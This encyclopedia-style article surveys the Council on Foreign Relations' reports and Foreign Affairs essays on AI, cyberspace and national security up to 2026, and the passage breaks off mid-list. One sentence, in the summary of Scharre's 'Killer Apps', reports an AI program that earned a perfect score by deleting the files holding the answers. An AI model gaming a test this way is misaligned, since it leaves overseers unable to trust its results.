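# The Council on Foreign Relations on AI, national security and digital policy

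## How the Council works, and its technology reports and essays up to 2022

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is an American membership organisation, think tank and publisher that deals with United States foreign policy. It was founded in 1921, shortly after the Senate refused to let the country join the League of Nations, and is based in New York, with a second office in Washington. It publishes *Foreign Affairs*, one of the most widely read magazines in the field. CFR took up digital technology late, sponsoring its first task force on cyberspace in 2013. For most of the following decade, its authors treated artificial intelligence (AI) as one of several technologies, alongside mobile networks, quantum computing and batteries.

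People outside the Council often confuse its members, its fellows and its magazine, *Foreign Affairs*. The Council had 5,519 members in June 2026, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). They are officials, executives, scholars, journalists and lawyers, and must be US citizens or permanent residents who have applied for citizenship. An existing member nominates each candidate, three or four other people write in support, and the board of directors elects new members twice a year. The fellows are a much smaller group of scholars and former officials who work in the think tank, publish under their own names, brief Congress and testify before it. In the year to June 2026 they produced more than 800 articles, op-eds and reports. The Council also holds nearly a thousand events a year. *Foreign Affairs* has a circulation of 222,000, its own editor and editorial independence, and most of its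 essays come from outsiders such as ministers, retired diplomats and professors. An essay there is evidence of what the editors thought worth publishing, but little evidence of what the Council's own fellows believe.

Gifts, dues, an endowment, the magazine and companies pay for all this. In the year to June 2026 the Council secured a record $80 million-plus in new major gifts, including $50 million from a single family foundation for a centre on peace and security. Its annual fund raised another $12.4 million, and *Foreign Affairs* took in just over $12 million. The Council's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) put the endowment at a little under $670 million in June 2025. More than a hundred companies belong to the corporate program, at $50,000, $75,000 or $100,000 a year. The top rate includes four one-hour briefings with a fellow, among other benefits, and the company may swap one briefing for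 a session with CFR's president. Corporate revenue came to $6.5 million in the year to June 2025, less than the magazine earned. The Council treats the dues as unrestricted money, so no company's payment is tied to a particular study. Technology firms also have connections to the Council beyond their dues. Ruth Porat, the president of Alphabet and Google, sits on the board, and in 2026 Nvidia and Google hosted an AI "boot camp" for the Council's major donors.

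CFR takes no institutional positions on policy, so its publications on AI express only their authors' views, and the authors are responsible for them. Staff constantly repeat this rule. Irina Faskianos, a CFR vice president, opened with it in November 2026 when she introduced *Global Rules and Risks Shaping AI Policy* (2026), a webinar for which more than 470 people had registered through the Council's program for state and local officials. The rule leaves fellows free to contradict one another, but the Council still influences what is published because someone there decides whom to hire and which subjects deserve a task force.

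Task forces come closest to expressing a collective view. CFR convenes a group of outsiders and fellows under two or three chairs, the group deliberates in private, and a project director writes the report. Each member then decides whether to join the consensus. Joining means endorsing "the general policy thrust and judgments reached by the group", but not necessarily every finding, and members can add additional or dissenting views at the end of the report. Six of the twenty members of the 2019 task force on innovation published such views, as did four of the twenty-five on the 2022 task force on cybersecurity. Once launched, a task force is independent of CFR and solely responsible for what it publishes.

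This method risks producing bland reports. Nathaniel Fick, a software executive who co-chaired the group behind *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (2022), acknowledged this at the report's launch, where he described how hard it was to get twenty-five people to agree and still say something bold. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, told the same audience that he had almost walked away at the start because the draft thesis went against what most of the members had spent their careers doing, though he eventually signed the report.

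### The digital program and its channels

The Digital and Cyberspace Policy program, a small unit formed in the mid-2010s, produced most of the Council's technology work before 2022. Its director, Adam Segal, is a specialist on China and technology who ran the 2013 task force and wrote both of the later reports described below. According to its web page, the program covers issues ranging from attacks on critical infrastructure and the fragmentation of the internet to AI governance and relations between governments and technology companies. Its other fellows now include Jim Baker, who works on strategic competition; Tony Oweke, who works on AI; and Kat Duffy, who also directs LEAD AI, a newer CFR program on putting AI to use.

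The program has had a blog for shorter pieces, *Net Politics*, where fellows and guests comment on cyber and technology policy as it happens. CFR's website carries explainers called backgrounders, and its podcasts include *Why It Matters* and, since the 2026 financial year, *The Spillover*, on how world events affect economics, finance and technology. CFR's education arm produces free teaching materials, including World101, an online introduction to international affairs, and classroom simulations in which students act as members of the National Security Council. At Indiana University Southeast, students, teachers and local leaders from three states used the materials in a campus-wide dialogue on whether and how to regulate AI.

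### Two task force reports

*Innovation and National Security: Keeping Our Edge* (September 2019) came from a group chaired by James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and William McRaven, a retired admiral. Its members included Eric Schmidt, then listed under Alphabet, and people from Apple and Facebook. The group argued that the United States was letting its lead in technology slip just as that lead had become harder to keep. New technologies were spreading faster. Private firms with global supply chains now developed much of what the armed forces needed, so the Pentagon could no longer steer industry as it had in the Cold War. China was both a large economic partner and a rival that stole intellectual property and combined state planning, large pools of data and a growing corps of engineers.

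The task force's diagnosis centred on federal spending on research and development, which had fallen from 1.86 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1964 to 0.66 percent in 2016. (The foreword, by CFR's then president Richard Haass, gives a conflicting peak of above 2 percent in the 1970s.) Businesses had raised their own spending over the same decades, but the task force did not consider this a substitute. Its members reasoned that basic research is too large and risky for any one company, and that much of what companies later sell depends on it. They cited a study in which nearly a third of patented US inventions in the 2010s relied on federally funded science.

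They therefore asked the White House and Congress to raise federal research spending from 0.7 to 1.1 percent of GDP, or from $146 billion to about $230 billion a year in 2018 dollars. On top of that, they wanted up to $20 billion a year for universities over five years, 25,000 undergraduate scholarships in science and engineering, and permanent residence for foreigners who earn advanced degrees in those fields at American universities. They supported the Trump administration's stand against Chinese cyber espionage but thought its tariffs and investment curbs hurt American innovation. They concluded that "slowing China down is not as effective as outpacing it."

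Congress partly followed the task force's advice. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 gave about $52 billion to the semiconductor industry and authorised some $170 billion over five years for the research agencies. An authorisation only permits spending, and the yearly budgets fell well short of it. The National Science Foundation received about $9 billion for 2024 against an authorised level of more than $15 billion. Federal research spending stayed near 0.7 percent of GDP, below the target. Its share of the US budget has halved in thirty years to 3 percent, according to the Committee for Economic Development, a business-backed policy group quoted in DQIndia's *US currently risks losing innovation edge*. In October 2022 the Biden administration also took the course the task force had rated lower, imposing broad export controls that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools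 to China. The members' forecast that China would soon be among the leading powers in AI has held up well, as has their judgement that the United States was ahead.

Three years later, Segal's second report, *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (July 2022), opened its findings with the sentence "The era of the global internet is over." For decades, American governments of both parties had promoted a single, open internet, on the theory that closed societies would have to join it or fall behind. Hillary Clinton made that argument in a 2010 speech as secretary of state, and Segal's own 2013 task force still believed that Washington could preserve it.

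The case rests on what governments had done. China filtered foreign content, policed its own platforms and taught its methods to officials from at least thirty countries. Russia passed a law in 2019 requiring yearly tests of its ability to disconnect from the global internet, and it blocked Facebook after invading Ukraine. Democracies had also imposed controls, for their own reasons. Germany fined platforms that left up criminal content, the European Union's privacy law restricted the movement of data, and India shut down the internet as many as 164 times in 2019 and 2020. Some of the evidence is weaker than the headline claim. The members cited 182 shutdowns across 34 countries in 2021, compared with 196 across 25 countries in 2018, so more countries were shutting down the internet but the total number of shutdowns had fallen.

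Having given up on one internet for everyone, the task force proposed a foreign policy with three parts:

- **A coalition.** The United States should join with allies and friends to keep a trusted network among themselves, held together by a digital trade agreement, privacy rules compatible with Europe's, and an international centre against cybercrime. A country would qualify by how it handles data, whether or not it is a democracy.
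- **Pressure and restraint.** Washington should combine sharper sanctions and more disruptive cyber operations against attackers with public promises to leave certain targets alone, such as election and financial systems.
- **Order at home.** Congress should pass a privacy law, and digital competition should become part of national security strategy.

The most carefully reasoned proposal, made by Segal (2022) in *From Defending the Open Internet to Confronting the Reality*, was for America, China and Russia to declare that they would stay out of one another's nuclear command systems. In a conventional war, a state might be tempted to hack its enemy's nuclear controls. The enemy, fearing that it was about to lose the ability to strike back, would then have a reason to launch first. Even spying on such a system could look like preparation for an attack. All three countries therefore share an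 interest in restraint, despite their other disputes. Declarations could serve as a modest confidence-building measure, lowering the risk of accidental conflict without limiting arsenals.

The twelve main findings, published about four months before ChatGPT came out, included one line on AI, a warning that it and other new technologies "will increase strategic instability".

Jason Pielemeier and Chris Riley, two former State Department officials who had worked on internet freedom, made the main objection. Pielemeier and Riley (2022), in *In Defense of the Global, Open Internet*, accepted many of the specific recommendations but attacked the goal. They argued that most governments had not yet chosen between an open and a controlled internet. If the United States declared the contest lost and sorted countries into friends and outsiders, they wrote, it would confirm the Chinese and Russian doctrine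 that each state rules its own network, and push undecided governments towards it. They argued that it would also abandon people in repressive states who use the internet to organise and report. They blamed the makeup of the task force, which had no one from civil society or digital rights groups. The membership list supports their criticism, as it includes people from Google, Salesforce, Northrop Grumman, venture capital firms and universities, along with former intelligence officials. Techdirt's *Can We Save A Truly Global Internet?* (2022) was ruder, and blamed the conclusion on political bureaucrats who did not understand the internet.

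Segal had partly answered this point in advance. At the July launch he said the idea was to consolidate the open internet among the countries willing to have one and then expand it, rather than abandon hope of it. Jami Miscik, who chaired the task force with Fick, expected the war in Ukraine to win over some undecided governments. The two sides disagreed about how a change in American rhetoric affects such governments, and neither had much evidence. They were also partly talking about different things. Pielemeier and Riley stressed that the internet's technical protocols still connect everyone, while nearly all the task force's evidence concerns law and censorship, which can divide a network even when its protocols still connect it.

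The coalition idea soon had an advocate in government. President Biden had nominated Fick as ambassador for cyberspace shortly before publication, and the Senate confirmed him that September, as OODA Loop's *The Era of the Global Internet is Over* (2022) reported. The State Department's 2024 strategy, written under him, called for "digital solidarity" among partners but kept the language of an open internet and human rights that the critics had wanted. Europe and the United States agreed on new terms for data transfers in 2023. Congress did not pass the privacy law in the three years after the report. The goal is still disputed. Komaitis (2026) argues in *How the Internet Can Survive an Era of Rivalry and Fragmentation* that defending an open, global internet has never been more urgent.

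### Three essays in *Foreign Affairs*

Both task forces took competition between states as given and asked how America could do better at it. Five months before the 2019 report, the Council's magazine had published *Killer Apps* (2019) by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. He argued that belief in an AI race would lead everyone to field unsafe systems, and that this, rather than falling behind, was the real danger for each country.

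He begins with the flaws of AI systems, which learn from data and can fail without warning when conditions differ from those in training. They can also score well without doing the job. One program, meant to match a set of answers, deleted the files that held them and got a perfect score. An enemy can exploit such flaws, as researchers showed by making a plastic turtle that a vision system classified as a rifle. Testing catches some of these problems, but it is slow and expensive, and it is never complete even for ordinary software. For example, the computers on F-22 fighters crashed when the planes first crossed the International Date Line.

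Suppose a government is building an AI tool that can break into an adversary's networks, and each side suspects the other of building one. Whoever deploys first gains a great deal, so suspicion alone gives both a reason to cut testing short, even if neither is near a breakthrough. Talk of an arms race therefore helps bring about the behaviour it describes. Scharre wanted more money for safety research, teams that attack AI systems before they enter service, calmer language from officials, and talks with China and Russia about uses that might be too dangerous for anyone.

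Many in the defence world would reply that lasting inferiority, which can lose a war, is a greater risk than an accident caused by a faulty weapon. They would add that a country that slows down to test has no assurance that its rival will do the same. Scharre has conceded to TIME that his worry about accidents is a minority view among national security officials, who tend to put staying ahead first. In a later article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he denies that an AI arms race exists but repeats that the perception of one could lead to corner-cutting.

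The rhetoric has since moved in the opposite direction from the one Scharre urged. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" and build an "AI-first" force, as quoted by the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute. In May 2025 he had cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half, though he justified this as a way to save money, not to beat China. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the mechanism Scharre described is already at work. It also blames AI companies and some AI safety organisations, which Scharre had not named, saying that their talk of an arms race and of speculative catastrophes has displaced the stricter testing standards long used for dangerous equipment. Nobody has produced a clear public case of a military AI accident that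 happened because a government was afraid of coming second. Scharre's assurance that there was no need to fear a robot uprising, and that the threat would come from humans, has aged less well, since by 2026 the loss of human control over AI was a central subject of policy debate.

Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, thought it was out of date to focus on governments, as Scharre does. His essay "The Technopolar Moment", published in *Foreign Affairs* in late 2021, begins with the days after the attack on the US Capitol that January. Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters, though no law or court required them to. Bremmer took this as a sign that the largest technology companies exercise a kind of sovereignty. They design the digital space where people increasingly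 work, argue and shop, so they make and enforce its rules to a degree that governments cannot match. Earlier corporate giants such as the East India Company held power over physical territory, where states could eventually take it back. Bremmer sorted technology companies by outlook into those that want open global markets, those that align themselves with a home government, and those whose founders expect technology to outgrow the state. He thought the shape of world order would depend on which outlook won.

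Stephen Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, soon replied in *Foreign Policy* that states would outlast the digital giants. Companies have no armies, and their staff, servers and bank accounts are on some government's territory. Beijing had already shown its power over such companies in November 2020, when it halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, days before it was due. Bremmer knew that governments were pushing back but doubted that they could regain control of the digital world itself.

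The war in Ukraine, which began a few months later, provided some evidence for each of them. Microsoft became one of the main public sources on Russian cyberattacks, and two American network operators, Cogent and Lumen, disconnected from Russian networks, decisions that mattered for foreign policy. Yet Russia was able to ban Facebook, Instagram and Twitter from its territory, and U.S. export controls soon determined which chips Nvidia could sell to China. Companies seem to decide a good deal for themselves, but within limits that a determined state can still change. In 2025, Bremmer's own concern shifted from firms escaping the state to the fusion of technological and state power, which he wrote about in the same magazine.

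In the autumn of 2022, *Foreign Affairs* published "Spirals of Delusion", in which the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace disputed the view, common at the time, that AI would favour dictators. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had argued in 2018 that central planning failed in the twentieth century because no one could process all the information in one place, and that AI might remove this handicap. "Spirals of Delusion" focuses instead on how leaders find out that a policy is failing. Democratic leaders get feedback, however noisy, from elections, a free press and open argument. Autocrats suppress that feedback, and their subordinates tell them what they want to hear.

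AI lets a ruler watch everyone without letting anyone speak, but it does not solve the problem, because a learning system is only as good as its data and fear distorts the data in a dictatorship. Citizens censor what they post, local officials falsify figures, and the police record people as threats because they have been told those people are threatening. A system trained on such records repeats the regime's assumptions and makes them seem objective. The ruler acts on them, which produces more records of the same kind, and the error grows. The three authors added that democracies have a similar problem, because algorithms that feed on engagement can deepen polarisation, but people there remain free to point out the mistake. They concluded that a rival that is deceiving itself is more dangerous, so Washington should not simply hope for its adversaries to be misinformed.

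Later evidence supports a narrower claim than Harari's, but doesn't settle the three authors' claim about the spiral. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that unrest led local governments in China to buy more facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases then reduced further unrest. So AI does help an autocracy control unrest. This is compatible with the spiral, since a government can get better at breaking up protests while getting worse at learning why people protest. The stronger claim, that AI leads rulers into large strategic mistakes, still lacks a documented case. Vladimir Putin's misjudgement of Ukraine in 2022 is the kind of error the three authors had in mind, but ordinary flattery and fear seem enough to explain it.

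## 2023 and 2024: how to govern AI and limit its military use

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year AI had gone from an occasional topic in *Foreign Affairs* to one of its main ones. The magazine published at least nine essays on AI between late February and late October 2023. Several authors worked in the industry or invested in it. Eric Schmidt was investing in AI companies, Girish Sastry worked at OpenAI, and Mustafa Suleyman ran the start-up Inflection AI. James Manyika, who had co-chaired the Council's 2019 task force, was by then a senior executive at Google.

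Schmidt's "Innovation Power", the first of these to appear, argued that the contest between the United States and China would be decided by which country was better at inventing, adopting and adapting new technology. The 2019 task force, of which he was a member, had argued much the same. A year later he narrowed the argument to war in *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (Milley and Schmidt 2024), written with Milley, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Sastry and Josh Goldstein warned that language models would make propaganda cheaper to produce and harder to detect, because a machine can reword one claim endlessly, whereas human operators tend to copy and paste. They did not expect any single defence to be enough. Manyika and the economist Michael Spence thought generative AI could end the long slowdown in productivity growth if its use spread well beyond technology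 companies and it helped workers more than it replaced them.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, compared an American approach to regulation that relies on markets, a Chinese one that serves the state, and a European one based on individual rights. She expected Europe's rules to have the widest influence abroad. The evidence since then is mixed. South Korea passed a broad AI law in December 2024 that, like Europe's, puts heavier duties on riskier systems. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk systems by up to sixteen months, partly out of concern for European competitiveness.

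### Three plans for governing AI

In "The Technopolar Moment", Ian Bremmer had argued that big technology companies hold a kind of sovereignty. He and Suleyman applied the idea to AI in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). They thought AI would defeat ordinary regulation because it combines several awkward features:

- It improves faster than legislatures work. By their figures, the computing power used to train the largest models had grown tenfold every year for a decade.
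- It also gets cheaper. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched it with models less than one-sixtieth of its size.
- Software is easy to copy or steal. Meta's Llama-1 leaked within days of its debut in March 2023.
- A system built for civilian use, such as diagnosing disease, might also help someone design a weapon.
- A few companies control the technology, and governments do not fully understand it.

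The paradox of the title is that AI's rapid progress creates problems for governments and also makes those problems harder to solve.

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted governance to be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted. Developers would have to show that their systems were reasonably safe, and the rules would change as the technology did. Companies would join summits and sign agreements alongside states, but states would keep the final veto. Every country would have to take part, since one careless country or company could release a model that harms everyone. Regulators would choose tools to suit each danger, because what works against disinformation will not work against a system that escapes human control.

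They proposed at least three institutions. A scientific panel, modelled on the UN's climate panel, would assess AI's capabilities and risks. The United States and China would look for ways to stop dangerous systems from spreading, perhaps with a third party monitoring chips and data centres. A "Geotechnology Stability Board" would prevent or respond to crises.

The idea for the board comes from financial regulation. In the Financial Stability Board, central bankers, finance ministries and regulators from many countries look for weaknesses that could endanger the whole system, then coordinate what national authorities do about them. Supervisors call this macroprudential policy, so Bremmer and Suleyman called their version "technoprudentialism". The largest AI companies would deal directly with the board, much as the largest banks get special attention from financial supervisors. But the Financial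 Stability Board has no legal power of its own and depends on national authorities that can license banks and close them, and hardly any country had such an authority for AI in 2023. Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted their board to be able to take down an extremely dangerous open-source model, but that does little good once people have downloaded copies.

A published letter faulted the essay for ignoring earlier work on AI policy. The complaint seems fair, because 193 countries had approved a global agreement on AI ethics in November 2021, but Bremmer and Suleyman's account of how policymakers had "begun to wake up" to AI starts in May 2023.

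Of the three proposed institutions, only the scientific panel exists in roughly the form proposed. The UN General Assembly created a forty-member panel in August 2025, with a mandate to assess evidence but no power to regulate. Nobody has set up the stability board.

Bremmer and Suleyman considered the nuclear comparison increasingly out of date. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, based their own proposal on it two months later in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). One of the two lessons they took from the Cold War was that rivals will not hand a decisive technology to a higher authority. In 1946 the United States proposed giving its atomic weapons to a new UN body, and the Soviet Union refused. Kissinger and Allison thought that Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development, and proposals for a global AI regulator,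 would fail for the same reason.

The more hopeful lesson is that enemies can still agree on particular dangers. Washington and Moscow each feared that other states or terrorists would get the bomb, so they worked together on the Nonproliferation Treaty and discussed how to secure their arsenals. They banned tests in the atmosphere to protect their own people from fallout. In 1972 they limited missile defences so that neither would feel it had to strike first in a crisis.

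Kissinger and Allison conceded that AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways. Private companies lead its development, and they are likely to give too little weight to national interests. Inspectors can count warheads, but AI is digital and its deployment is hard to observe. AI also develops too fast for negotiations that last decades. The difficulty of verification weakens their case most, because the treaties they admired depended on each side being able to check on the other.

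Their immediate requests were modest. They wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to talk privately about AI around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November, each explaining how he saw the risks and what his government was doing about them. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare the next round of talks. In the United States, a national commission would propose binding safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before the release of any new model. Formal negotiations would come later, along with an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

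Biden and Xi met, and Lawfare reported that they agreed to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Officials held a first round in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. A new official dialogue followed in September 2026, but there is still no international agency. Others took up the case for arms control, including the CFR fellow Chris McGuire in 2026.

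Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Paul Scharre, whose "Killer Apps" had warned against racing to deploy unsafe systems, offered a partial answer to the counting problem in *How to Prevent an AI Catastrophe* (2023). Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects. Only the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied the equipment needed to make the most advanced ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Anderljung wrote with Sastry, Heim and others, argues more fully that compute is easier to detect, measure and restrict than data or algorithms, and comes from very few suppliers.

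Anderljung and Scharre proposed a registry of who owns advanced chips, to stop smugglers diverting them to banned buyers. Since an approved company can also build something dangerous, they also proposed a licensing system for frontier AI, run by a new body in the Commerce or Energy Department. Before training a model, a company would assess and report the risks, and the regulator could demand changes such as better protection against theft. After training, the company would test whether the model was controllable and whether it had dangerous abilities. Outside teams would then look for flaws the company had missed. The regulator could allow a wide release, allow it with safeguards, or forbid it, and could later withdraw a model that proved worse than expected.

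Anderljung and Scharre admitted that strict rules could slow innovation and entrench a few big companies, but answered that the pharmaceutical and nuclear power industries had advanced under regulation. A harder problem is that the controls weaken with time. Each year chips deliver more for the same money and engineers find ways to train with fewer of them, so developers can eventually build a dangerous model without the giant data centre that would have alerted regulators. China is developing its own chipmaking tools, and thieves can steal a finished model or insiders can leak it. Anderljung and Scharre therefore saw licensing as a way to gain time, which governments should use to screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for new pathogens and strengthen the computer security of power plants and other infrastructure.

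Open models shorten the time available for regulation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download that roughly matched one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. An American licensing agency would have had no authority over DeepSeek, and no regulator can withdraw a model that thousands of people already have. The case for controlling chips is stronger for the newest and most expensive systems, which still need vast amounts of compute. Scharre repeated that case in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024).

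The United States did not adopt the plan. Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies report their largest training runs and share safety test results, but it did not require them to get permission, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration also dropped a Biden rule on worldwide chip exports in May 2025, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. By late 2026 the United States still had no federal licensing system for AI. The European Union came closer with its AI Act, which obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market, but developers still don't need a licence before they train one.

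### Flournoy's case for moving faster

Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Obama, thought the United States was adopting military AI too slowly. In *AI Is Already at War* (2023), she wrote that AI had helped analysts predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine months ahead, and that the armed forces were using it to plan budgets and schedule repairs. She worried most about a war over Taiwan, where China would be fighting close to home with larger forces, while American ships and aircraft would arrive from far away in smaller numbers. Swarms of cheap drones, with one operator controlling several, could partly offset that disadvantage.

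Most of her recommendations concern how the Pentagon works. It spends years writing specifications for software that is out of date by the time it is delivered, and its buyers have learned to avoid risk. Promising prototypes can run out of money while they wait for the next budget. She asked for shared data systems, specialist buyers with their own career path, and bridge funding from Congress. She also wanted more spending on testing, partly because one disastrous failure could turn soldiers and lawmakers against the technology.

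Flournoy disclosed in the essay that she had advised Shield AI, whose drone appears in its opening scene, and was advising Rhombus Power, another company whose work she praised. *Foreign Affairs*' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Transform the Military?* (2023) also identified her to listeners as a co-founder of the consultancy WestExec Advisors. She had a commercial interest in faster procurement, though that does not make her wrong about it.

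Officials have taken up Flournoy's call for speed more readily than her call for care, as Pete Hegseth's AI strategy and his cuts to weapons testing suggest. She had suggested that the Pentagon might require its vendors to put guardrails on their AI. By March 2026, however, the Pentagon was insisting on having Anthropic's models without guardrails, according to *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Anthropic defended the guardrails, and its chief executive warned of mass surveillance and weapons that choose whom to kill.

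### Accidents at sea and nuclear weapons

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn have worked on the narrower question of how rivals that are both adopting military AI can avoid a war that neither wants. They propose confidence-building measures, which can include sharing information, letting observers in, agreeing on rules for encounters between forces, or limiting how forces operate.

Some of this work was done outside the Council. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had already written about such measures with Scharre for CNAS (2021), and with Kahn while both were at the university. He joined CFR in August 2021, was a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, and then returned. Kahn published her two essays on the subject in November 2022 and June 2023, while she was a CFR research fellow, and had moved to Georgetown University by January 2024.

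The later essay, Kahn's *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023), begins with a collision over the Black Sea on March 14, 2023. Two Russian jets harassed an American Reaper drone for nearly half an hour, dumping fuel on it, until one clipped its propeller and the operators had to crash it into the water. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed an Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 to stop such behaviour between their ships and aircraft. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the Russian manoeuvres would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

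People were steering the Reaper throughout, but Kahn wanted governments to prepare for incidents in which no one is steering, and proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement. If an American patrol boat that navigates by itself hit a Chinese warship in the South China Sea, the Chinese captain could not tell whether the software had failed, someone had hacked the boat, or Washington had ordered the ramming, and there would be no crew to ask. Under the agreement, the United States would already have told China that self-steering boats were operating in the area. After the collision, a named American officer would call a Chinese counterpart, report that no one had ordered the manoeuvre, and pull back other boats of the same type. The two navies would exchange records of the boat's course and review the case at a regular meeting. These steps would give the captain a reason to wait before firing.

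In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz acknowledges several weaknesses in the agreement. No one can see from outside how autonomous a boat is, so a government could blame software for a deliberate attack. Sharing technical information might reveal a weapon's abilities or help a rival improve its own weapons. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, and says the 1972 original reduced the danger only mildly. An agreement designed to explain accidents would also not have stopped the Russian pilots in Kahn's opening example, who meant to harass the drone and received medals from Moscow.

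The idea attracted some support. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible, and CNAS published *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), on measures for uncrewed systems in Asia. In 2026 Horowitz still presented the agreement as something governments could negotiate. A looser statement of principles, the American-led Political Declaration on military AI, has attracted more support. More than forty countries had endorsed it by November 2023, and the total later reached sixty.

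Kahn's *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* (2022) proposed that the five major nuclear powers jointly declare that a human must confirm any nuclear launch, and that they keep nuclear arms off uncrewed vehicles such as drone submarines. She cited Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of an American attack to be false and reported it as an error. She feared that automation would remove people like him. She argued that the declaration would be easy to sign because it only put existing practice into words.

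Two years later the Biden-Xi agreement gave her part of what she wanted. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* dismissed it as a promise not to do something neither leader would have considered. The Arms Control Association, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, welcomed the agreement but saw a greater danger in AI elsewhere in the warning and command system, where it could give leaders false confidence in what they are told. Under the agreement's definition, a president who bases the final decision on a mistaken computer analysis is still in control. Horowitz's list of major powers that have made such a commitment also omits Russia, which is reportedly developing an uncrewed nuclear torpedo.

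Horowitz doubts that AI will necessarily make nuclear war more likely. AI could help an attacker find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, but launchers move, and an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them at once. Faster detection of a launch might even give leaders more time to think. But developers have to train warning systems on simulated attacks because there have been almost no real ones, and operators tend to trust a new system too much until they learn its faults. He expects governments to take the greatest risks when they doubt that their weapons would survive a first strike, and names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as likely cases. He recognises that such governments also have the least reason to sign a pledge like Kahn's. He admits that there is little evidence yet to test any of this.

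### Cheap weapons in large numbers

Horowitz's best-known idea since his return to CFR is "precise mass". For decades the United States bought small numbers of very accurate, very expensive weapons. Commercial parts and cheap guidance now let many countries, and some militias, launch accurate weapons in large numbers. On the Council's podcast *Are We Ready?*, he described the Houthis in Yemen firing drones at American ships. The drones cost about $20,000 each, and the ships shot them down with $2 million missiles. A rich country can afford that against a militia, but would run out of missiles in a long war with China.

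Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, treat that year's war with Iran as clear evidence that the change had happened. The columnist Fareed Zakaria borrows their phrase in *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*, which reports that the United Arab Emirates faced 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in eight days. These figures show how heavily armies now rely on drones, but not that drones win wars. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) takes the opposing view. It argues that Western countries have put too much faith in machines, and that machines will make wars easier to start and harder to finish without removing the need for large numbers of soldiers.

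Precise mass also makes it harder to keep people in control. Officials often promise a "human in the loop", a phrase Horowitz finds misleading. He takes it to mean that a person is responsible for the decision to use force, and he points out that nobody supervises a bullet after a soldier fires it. In a war with China, jamming would cut the link between many drones and their operators, so a weapon that could not finish its task alone would often be useless. He is confident that the United States will keep a person accountable for each use of force, but less sure about autocracies, whose leaders may prefer machines because they do not trust their own soldiers.

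## From 2025: competition with China, and the Council's influence and critics

On March 10, 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, spoke at a Council meeting to about 150 people in the hall and 350 online. He told Michael Froman, CFR's president, that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Programmers would still decide what to build and judge whether a design was secure, he said, until AI took over those tasks too. Within days, Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as a threat to thousands of jobs.

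Amodei's deadlines fell in September 2025 and March 2026, and his forecast roughly held for Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming tool, wrote in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of its code was AI-generated, as Fortune (2026) reported. But Amodei had not limited his forecast to Anthropic, which is about the most favourable case for it because the company sells a coding model.

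Such meetings give an executive a respectful hour, on the record, with people who make or influence policy. Froman began by asking how Amodei would answer a cynic who thought Anthropic's safety mission was marketing. Amodei replied with examples he chose himself, including a delay of about six months in releasing the first version of Claude, the company's AI model. The Council holds similar events with and for officials, including the launch of Nathaniel Fick's cyberspace report and the AI webinar for state and local officials.

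### A test for intervening in markets

Eight months after Amodei's visit, a task force of twenty-five published *U.S. Economic Security* (2025). The group's chairs were Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary; Justin Muzinich, a deputy treasury secretary in Donald Trump's first term who now runs an investment firm; and James Taiclet, the head of the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Jonathan Hillman, a CFR fellow, wrote the report. The members included scholars of China and of semiconductors, former officials, and executives from Dell, JPMorganChase, Citigroup and McKinsey.

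They wanted officials to ask four questions before intervening in a market for the sake of national security:

- **Is the market failing in a way that harms security?** An unfriendly country might control a vital supply, for example, or investors might avoid something strategically important because it is too risky.
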